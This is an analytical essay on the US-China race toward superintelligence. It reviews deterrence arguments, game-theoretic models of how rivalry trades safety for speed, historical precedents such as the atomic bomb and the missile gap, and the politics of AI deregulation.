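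Another problem is that no single company owns the national lead. Several American companies are close to one another, and one that paused for four months would probably fall behind another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Only the government could make them all pause. The argument therefore depends heavily on Amodei's proposal for binding tests, and a government that wanted the lead without the tests would gain much less safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if nobody can stop when it is.

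The settlement is also doubtful because China would have to rely on a promise of noninterference from a state that could soon break it with little risk. China might prefer to attack before that state's lead was complete.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, thinks nuclear weapons would protect even a state without AGI. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces and economy. Now a weak state with nuclear weapons can destroy a stronger one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. Even a country made enormously rich by AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear rival.

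To change this, AI would have to enable either a strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts both. A disarming strike would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, it would succeed about 37% of the time with steps that were each 99.9% reliable, and about 90% of the time with steps that were each 99.99% reliable. Without realistic tests, planners could hardly tell which level of reliability they had.

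The rival would also respond. It could cut its command systems off from outside networks, build decoys, or move its weapons around at random. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle bombs in or leave them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon relays a suggestion that states worried about their missile submarines becoming easy to detect in the oceans could keep them in large lakes.

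Amodei isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who run the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Or a country might fall gradually to surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He also argues that a country could defend itself against AI only with AI of comparable power.

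The last claim seems too strong. A state may need good AI to fight off drones or cyberattacks, but it doesn't need AI to disconnect a computer or hide a warhead. Gradual takeover is harder to answer. Fearon accepts that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, but he finds it fanciful and expects AI propaganda mostly to make people trust one another less.

Fearon's argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them, a limit that matters to American allies. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from others, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Countermeasures also take time and money, and a hurried effort to restore deterrence would create new dangers. AI could therefore shift the balance of power substantially without giving anyone world domination. That is a good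 reason to want to be ahead, but it justifies much less risk than the threat of world domination would.

### Whether a lead would last

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no obvious finish line like the Moon landing in the space race. Each new capability gives its owner an advantage only until the other side gets it too. To win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, cripple it, or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials who mean this by "winning" should say so openly.

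They also argue that knowledge of how to build AI leaks to rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. More recently, Anthropic documented how three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest its models' answers in more than 16 million exchanges. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rival too.

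Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that make the most advanced chips. These depend on factories and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than an idea. If Arbel and Tokson are right, the American lead in chips should last longer than the lead in models, and Amodei's coalition makes more sense as an attempt to control chips than as a race to develop AI quickly.

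In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one achieves superintelligence. Wang doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly, as it failed to do with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage is decisive immediately. Roggeveen points out that it mattered a great deal who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but much less who came second in the Cold War. The American monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949 and didn't allow the United States to dominate the Soviet Union.

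Defenders reply that AI, unlike bombs, can improve itself. Amodei worries that this could give the leader a "runaway advantage". Suppose some measure of capability doubles every six months. A state three months ahead of its rival is then about 1.4 times as capable. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes it eight times as capable.

The lag, measured in months, could also grow. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research. It cites an estimate that Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, will roughly halve between 2026 and 2027. A country short of chips would then improve its AI more slowly, even if it knew everything its rival knew.

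This is the defenders' best reply, and it is hard to assess. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industry and electricity as the eventual limits. If each improvement is harder than the last, the leader slows down first and the follower catches up. But Amodei reports that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so the process has at least partly begun. It is still unclear whether the gains will compound for long enough to make a lead of months decisive.

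Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise two objections that apply even if there is an intelligence explosion. First, there may be no single decisive advance, so the winner might have to be fifteen levels of capability ahead rather than one. Second, a decisive lead only helps the winner if somebody remains in control of the AI, which becomes less likely the faster AI progresses.

The second objection is a serious problem for the argument that a leader can use its lead to improve safety. A leader that pauses for four months gives up a factor of about 1.6 in capability if capability doubles every six months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. Rapid self-improvement makes a small lead more valuable, but it also means that a pause uses up much more of the lead, just when safety work would be most urgent.

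### Whether winning would prevent permanent tyranny

A government doesn't need to dominate the world to make its rule at home permanent. If China got very capable AI a year after the United States, its government could still use it on its own citizens. Amodei accepts this, and fears a world divided into autocratic blocs that can neither defeat one another nor be overthrown from within. Getting there first would therefore protect Chinese people only if the winner then kept the technology out of their government's hands or persuaded it to accept limits. It would do more to protect people in other countries, whom a Chinese government with a decisive lead might otherwise rule.

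An elected government could also abuse this power. Amodei lists democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party, and includes AI companies further down, so Current Affairs isn't quite fair when it complains that he divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Fearon goes further and argues that if AI really did give its owner godlike powers, racing for them wouldn't make much sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

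### Whether someone else would build it anyway

If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually. The argument for hurrying also requires that a rival would build it about as soon if the United States slowed down.

This is doubtful, partly because of what supporters of the race say themselves. Anthropic says China has stayed close because of its talented researchers, but also because it uses American chips and copies American models. If copying matters that much, an American slowdown would slow China too, because there would be less to copy. Chinese laboratories would not stop, and their researchers have made advances of their own. But a company that can stay a few months behind the leader could take much longer to make the same progress by itself.

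Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing would be in a state's interest even if most of the argument were right. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They lower the 2 to 1, because of the risks of racing, and then lower the 4 to 3, because racing alone may not bring a decisive advantage:

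| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 whatever it does, but if B races, A still does better by racing. Racing is therefore never worse for A, so with these payoffs A would have no reason to hold back if its choice had no effect on B.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think A's choice does affect B, because racing can be self-fulfilling. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the same criticism of Aschenbrenner's essays. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B will hold back if A races. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4, to A. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that B also holds back, so it is better if that chance is above about 47%. American restraint would therefore have to raise the chance of Chinese restraint from 20% to about 47%. That is a large increase, but it may be achievable if China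 isn't racing in the first place.

The threshold is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, since they think no rival is. But they note that a catastrophe such as human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between the two were likely enough to end that way, racing would be worth less to A than the 0 it gets by losing, and A would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Aschenbrenner would rank these outcomes the other way round, because he thinks freedom and democracy might not survive a defeat.

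## How rivalry trades safety for speed

In a simple game, a state either races or holds back, but a real developer can also choose how many precautions to take while racing. It can test a new model for a month or a week, and give safety research a large or small share of its chips. Several economists and political scientists have modelled this choice to work out how much safety rivals would give up, and what would make them give up more.

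These results come from models, and nobody has measured how much extra risk the US or Chinese government would accept to come first. The results depend on the models' assumptions, so their predictions about whether a change raises or lowers the risk are more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

### The basic model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

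Suppose a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team with capability 0.6 chooses 0.2. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the weaker team wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with dropping precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds at most 1 to its score. If µ is 10, that will rarely change who wins, but if µ is 0.1, it will nearly always decide the race.

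A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. American officials who thought a Chinese victory would be half as bad as losing control of AI would have an enmity of 0.5.

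Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. (This is less strange than it sounds, because a developer can know its budget and its staff without knowing how hard the AI will be to build.) All teams then face the same choice, and the question is which level of safety none of them would want to leave:

1. If every team chooses *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, say 0.01, raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ.
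3. Its own win is worth *s* to it on average, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the cut gains it 0.01 × *se*/µ.
4. The cut also makes its AI 0.01 more likely to fail, which matters only if it wins. That costs it 0.01 × 1/*n*.
5. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which means *se*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least as large as *en*, this formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which rises with enmity and the number of teams and falls as skill becomes more important. As in the prisoner's dilemma, every team would do better if all of them took full precautions, but each would then gain by reducing its own slightly.

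If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is lower. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. They are unlikely to win, and their own AI can harm them only if they do.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, written Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader has to cut its safety until the second team gains nothing by overtaking. The two values are then equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

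With two teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row, but the 0% slightly overstates the benefit. That example is exactly on the boundary where µ equals *en*, and at an enmity of 0.6 the risk is already 17%.

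Lower enmity also reduces the danger much less when rivals don't know each other's capabilities. At an enmity of only 0.1, the formulas still give a 39% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, but about 10% if every team's capability is known to all. A weak team has so little to lose by cutting corners that even slight enmity is enough to make it do so, and stronger teams then drop some precautions to stay ahead. Two governments that became friendlier but kept their programs secret might therefore gain less safety than they hoped.

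More competitors usually raise the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risks in the table from 0% to 60%, from 56% to 72% and from 42% to 67%. But the risk can fall when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5, it is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak and desperate.

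*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though each would expect to be better off if nobody reached AGI. Whether one counts the United States as a single team or as several companies therefore matters a good deal.

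### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can be harmful. In their model, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Whether it is better for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the circumstances.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the stronger has a capability of 0.9. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety of 0.9/1.5, or 0.6, and the risk is 40% however capable the rival is. If it does know, the risk is lower when the gap between them is wide and much higher when the gap is narrow. Against a rival at 0.1, it has an advantage of 0.8, so it can take full precautions and the risk is zero. Against a rival at 0.85, its advantage is only 0.05, so it cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk is 90%.

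With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge of capabilities lowers the average risk as long as µ, the importance of skill, is below about 1.67. Above that, secrecy is safer. At µ = 3, the risk is about 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 16% if it knows both. Under secrecy, only weak teams take risks, so a reckless team can win only if both teams are weak, and this quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When capabilities are public, teams take risks if they are close in capability, which becomes rare more slowly. At an enmity of 1, public knowledge makes no difference up to µ = 1 and raises the risk beyond that.

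American and Chinese developers know only part of what their rivals can do. Anyone can test the models that companies release, but the laboratories' internal models are hidden. The two countries' released models are only a few months apart, and in this theoretical model, a gap that small makes knowledge of a rival's capabilities dangerous.

That result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the 2013 model but gives the weaker of two states some chance of winning. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 5, and 98% when *m* is 20. When *m* is 0, the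 race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, secrecy was more dangerous than openness when decisiveness (*m*) was below 6, and less dangerous above that. Once luck plays a part, two states that know they are level have much less reason to cut safety, since a small cut no longer settles the race. Weak states that can't see their rivals' capabilities change their behaviour less, and luck lets them win more often. For a perfectly decisive race with the same µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public, so openness does almost no extra harm. The case for secrecy as a safety measure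 therefore looks weak unless the race is very decisive, and even then secrecy may help little.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles it didn't have, the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the United States built quickly. In 1961 Washington learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistake can't explain most of the build-up. The paper's four historical cases show how the model could apply but don't test it.

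How much safety a government gives up depends partly on how decisive it believes a lead would be. A government that expects an intelligence explosion will think that even a small lead could be decisive, so in the model it gives up more safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk if the hype is wrong.

### What makes enmity high

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity comes from both existing rivalry and the size of the prize. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. But even bitter enemies won't take enormous risks to build a slightly better fighter jet, because they would lose little by coming second.

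The argument for building superintelligence first can therefore raise the risk itself. Officials who become convinced that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage have higher enmity, even if they feel no differently about China. In the two-team example with public capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 on both sides increases the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. The argument might still be right, since a Chinese victory might really be that bad, but its supporters have to count the extra danger from both sides believing something similar.

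In the 2013 model, every team has the same enmity, which is unlikely to be true of two governments. The reasoning behind the formula Δ/*e* suggests that when capabilities are public, the second team's enmity is the relevant one, because the leader cuts its safety until that team no longer wants to overtake it. A leader with no enmity toward its rival would still cut safety if the rival hated the thought of losing.

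Armstrong and colleagues also cap enmity at 1. They mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, but exclude them from the model. Someone who would rather lose control of AI than see China win belongs in that group, while someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any defeat has an enmity close to zero. The model also has only one kind of disaster, which is equally bad for everybody. It leaves out war between the teams, winners that rule badly, and accidents that harm one country more than the other.

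The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, but both countries may deploy dangerous systems before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, and find that this makes the race more dangerous. When neither state knows anyone's capability, µ is 1, enmity is 1, and the race is perfectly decisive, the chance of disaster is 50%, as before, if only the winner's safety matters, and 75% if both states' precautions count equally. A state with an enmity of 1 finds its rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it gains nothing from its own precautions when the rival wins. Yet those precautions slow it down by the same amount whoever benefits from them.

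Emery-Xu and colleagues add that democracies may care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. If so, a democracy racing against an autocracy would take fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. They base this assumption on the care democracies take to limit casualties in war. That is weak evidence about AI, especially when American politicians regularly cite China as a reason for fewer safety rules.

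### Time and learning

In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once, all at the same time. Nobody learns how to make AI safer or sees a rival speed up and responds. The model therefore leaves out what is supposed to be the main benefit of going slowly, which is that developers can use the time to learn.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models two states that start with limited knowledge of a technology and may each learn more in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology with no risk, so it can benefit from waiting, provided its rival doesn't win first.

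In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard (the state that is behind) has little chance of winning, the laggard doesn't deploy anything until it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys the best AI it has, which it barely understands. In one of the paper's examples, this has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, whereas if the laggard caught up, it could deploy something equally capable with a 1% chance. The leader may also take more risk to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

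A little experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks with safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this effect in a two-player race between online volunteers, although the volunteers played companies, not governments.

China's publicly released AI models are only months behind, so it looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. If the model by Stafford and colleagues is roughly right, American export controls could make the race safer by putting the lead out of China's reach, or more dangerous by leaving China with just enough computing power to gamble. The researchers warn against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, because reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk, and they can't say the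 same of most other factors.

Better safety technology can either raise or lower the overall risk of disaster. In the paper's example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the newest version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, both states avoid it. If safety research lowers that chance to 16%, both states start using it, and the overall chance that the race ends in disaster rises. Further improvements then lower the overall risk, because the states are already using the most dangerous version and can't respond by choosing a worse one. When enmity is high, rivals are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already, so safety research is more likely to help. These results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them, which real states might not do.

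This gives us reason to doubt that somewhat safer technology always makes the race safer. It doesn't justify stopping safety research, since a large enough improvement helps even in the model.

A state may want to know whether its rival has stopped racing, as well as how capable that rival is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of disaster and would both prefer to stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If each finds out slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster strikes. But when trust is limited, a moderate improvement in transparency can do harm, because each firm becomes more willing to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Both papers are about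 firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

This weakens the lesson that ignorance is safest, because the uninformed teams in the 2013 model could not respond to each other's restraint. Secrecy that hides a close race from two states would also hide the fact that one of them had slowed down.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In the 2013 model, a team with zero enmity has no reason to cut any precautions. Rivalry therefore accounts for all of the danger in the model, but only because it includes no other reason to hurry. Real developers also have reason to hurry because they want the benefits of AI sooner and would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

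*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these reasons. It models three laboratories in one country during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can do the work of machine learning engineers and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the winner of the commercial contest gets four times as much as each of the others, which is an enmity of 0.75 in the terms of the 2013 model.

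With Gan's numbers, laboratories that race finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held them all to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

To explain the difference, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. The paper measures danger by adding up the monthly hazard over the whole takeoff. The total is about 1.39 at full speed, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the laboratories would accept another month if it reduced the total by 0.0025, just enough to compensate them for getting their profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much.

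Part of the difference arises because each laboratory ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. It counts only a third of the extra danger, so it demands three times the reduction, 0.0075 instead of 0.0025. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest, because a laboratory that waits gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

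It is harder to say how much of the catastrophe risk comes from each cause, because they make each other worse. If Gan removes the contest and leaves the rest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. That is about 91% of the way to the common rule. If Gan instead first makes each laboratory count all the harm its speed does, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the last 39% of the improvement. The paper reports both orders and their average, and repeats the exercise for a less dangerous takeoff:

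| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The contest is the larger cause on average if the takeoff is very dangerous, and the smaller one if it is moderately dangerous. The headline figure of 91% is the highest in the table and should be read alongside the others.

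These are estimates of size only in a loose sense. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to whatever level would make them do that. The method fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and the neglect of harm to others would alone be enough to make laboratories go at least that fast. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe. Gan replies, reasonably, that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the overall risk, but many researchers may still hold views for which the split can't be calculated.

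Other results in the paper resemble the problem that Stafford and colleagues found with safety improvements. If all three laboratories raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they also spend more on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it therefore doesn't slow the race in the model.

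Gan's laboratories compete for customers under one government, so the percentages can't simply be applied to the United States and China. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), deals with agreements between countries. Governments would compete for security or power, and there is no good way to say what a month's head start is worth in either. But the other reasons for haste apply to states too. Even if the United States and China had no quarrel and no fear of each other, each might move faster than would be best for both, because each would count mainly its own losses from a catastrophe.

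## What the record shows about rivalry and caution

In the models, rivals give up safety when they fear coming second. Governments have competed over dangerous technologies before, and three of those contests left good records of what officials believed and what was true. These famous races show how fear of a rival affects people, though three cases can't show how often states hold back.

### The atomic bomb, 1939–1945

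The American bomb project grew out of fear of Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. By the time the US Army took charge of the project in 1942, German officials had decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but nobody in Washington knew that. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered the following May.

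J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that its staff never pushed harder for speed than between the German surrender and the bombing of Japan. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. At least one scientist left once the German threat had faded, but nearly everyone stayed.

By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and officials had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. They had also spent about $2 billion and were thinking about the Soviet Union. President Truman put off the Potsdam conference with Stalin partly so that the test could come first.

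A race can therefore outlast the rival that started it. If American officials became convinced that China was not seeking superintelligence, their companies would still have customers to win and data centers to pay for. The case is weaker evidence that momentum alone can sustain a race, because the war was still going on.

The history of the atomic bomb also includes a precaution that people in a hurry might have skipped. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe and others calculated that it almost certainly couldn't. They understood the physics well enough to do this, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for loss of control of AI. The bomb project was also a single government programme with no domestic competitor, so one order from the president could have stopped it.

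### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The following August, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. They estimated what Soviet factories could produce because nobody had been able to count the missiles.

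President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because American spy planes had found so few signs of deployed missiles. He couldn't explain why without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. In February 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet Union was not ahead, but a month later Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles anyway. That September, using satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, still well above the true figure of about four.

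The fear led the United States to take more risks with its own weapons. The US Air Force worried that Soviet missiles could destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept some in the air, armed with hydrogen bombs. In January 1961 one of these planes broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety engineer, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. The flights went on until 1968, when another bomber crashed in Greenland. By then the Soviet Union did have hundreds of missiles, though historians disagree about how much of its build-up was a response to the American one.

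The missile gap is the best precedent for a race that begins with a mistake about the rival. It also supports the finding that secrecy can be dangerous, because the people with the best information couldn't share it. But American officials know much more about Chinese AI than their predecessors knew about Soviet missiles, because they can examine public models and satellite images of data centers. They can't tell from these sources what a laboratory is training now or how careful it is being.

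### Soviet biological weapons, 1972–1992

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its own programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

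In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites and found no weapons programme there. It is hard to know how far Soviet leaders shared this belief. Ambitious biologists who wanted funding were also telling them that genetic engineering would produce new weapons.

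People who distrust any AI agreement with Beijing have a good precedent in biological weapons. The United States publicly ended its program and signed a treaty, but the Soviet Union continued its own. The United States lost little, though, because it had nuclear weapons and little military use for germs. A state that gave up the most capable AI would lose far more, so it should be more tempted to cheat. However, a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, while frontier AI needs enormous data centers that are much harder to hide.

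### China as an argument against regulation

The Americans were wrong about German progress toward an atomic bomb and about Soviet missiles, and Soviet scientists were wrong about American germ weapons. American politicians may now be making a similar mistake about China. In the earlier cases, governments cited a rival to justify building more weapons themselves, whereas in AI they mostly cite one to justify leaving companies alone.

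Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest critique of this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, first released in August 2025. Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this argument, each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk, so a country should win first and make rules later.

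In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the White House that state rules could "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. In 2023 Amodei warned senators that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years, but he also said that an American pause would only give power to adversaries.

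Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing, though the evidence is thinner because Chinese officials deliberate in private. When China finished its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped draft requirements for blanket licensing and strict accuracy. It kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and political controls on content. Fear of the United States may explain the changes, but so may a wish for a successful industry. The requirements that China kept are still heavier than anything in US federal law, which weakens the argument that American rules would let an unregulated competitor win the race.

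Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down substantially, and the benefits of that lead outweigh the dangers of rushing. Abiri rejects all three claims, though the evidence is stronger against some than others.

Abiri points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025 in a popular ranking based on users' votes. American companies had attracted about twelve times as much private investment as Chinese companies in 2024. But American companies have kept a lead of several months by continuing to advance, and they could lose it during a long pause.

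Stricter safeguards can take substantial resources. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI added monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. A company that adopts such measures alone falls behind a little. The claim that good rules needn't slow innovation has therefore become harder to defend, though it may be true of rules that require companies to publish their safety plans. The disadvantage of acting alone is a reason to apply stricter safeguards to every company, so Abiri's case against deregulation doesn't depend on the claim that safety takes almost no resources.

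The strongest objection to rushing is that a country may gain little from it. A dangerous model built in California can harm Americans as easily as one built in Beijing, and a rival may copy or steal the California model within months.

### A promise withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules requiring stricter safeguards for more capable models. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

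Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models arrive before such trials end. Second, the company blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". Third, it said that the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Protecting a model against the most capable state hackers, for instance, would probably require government help.

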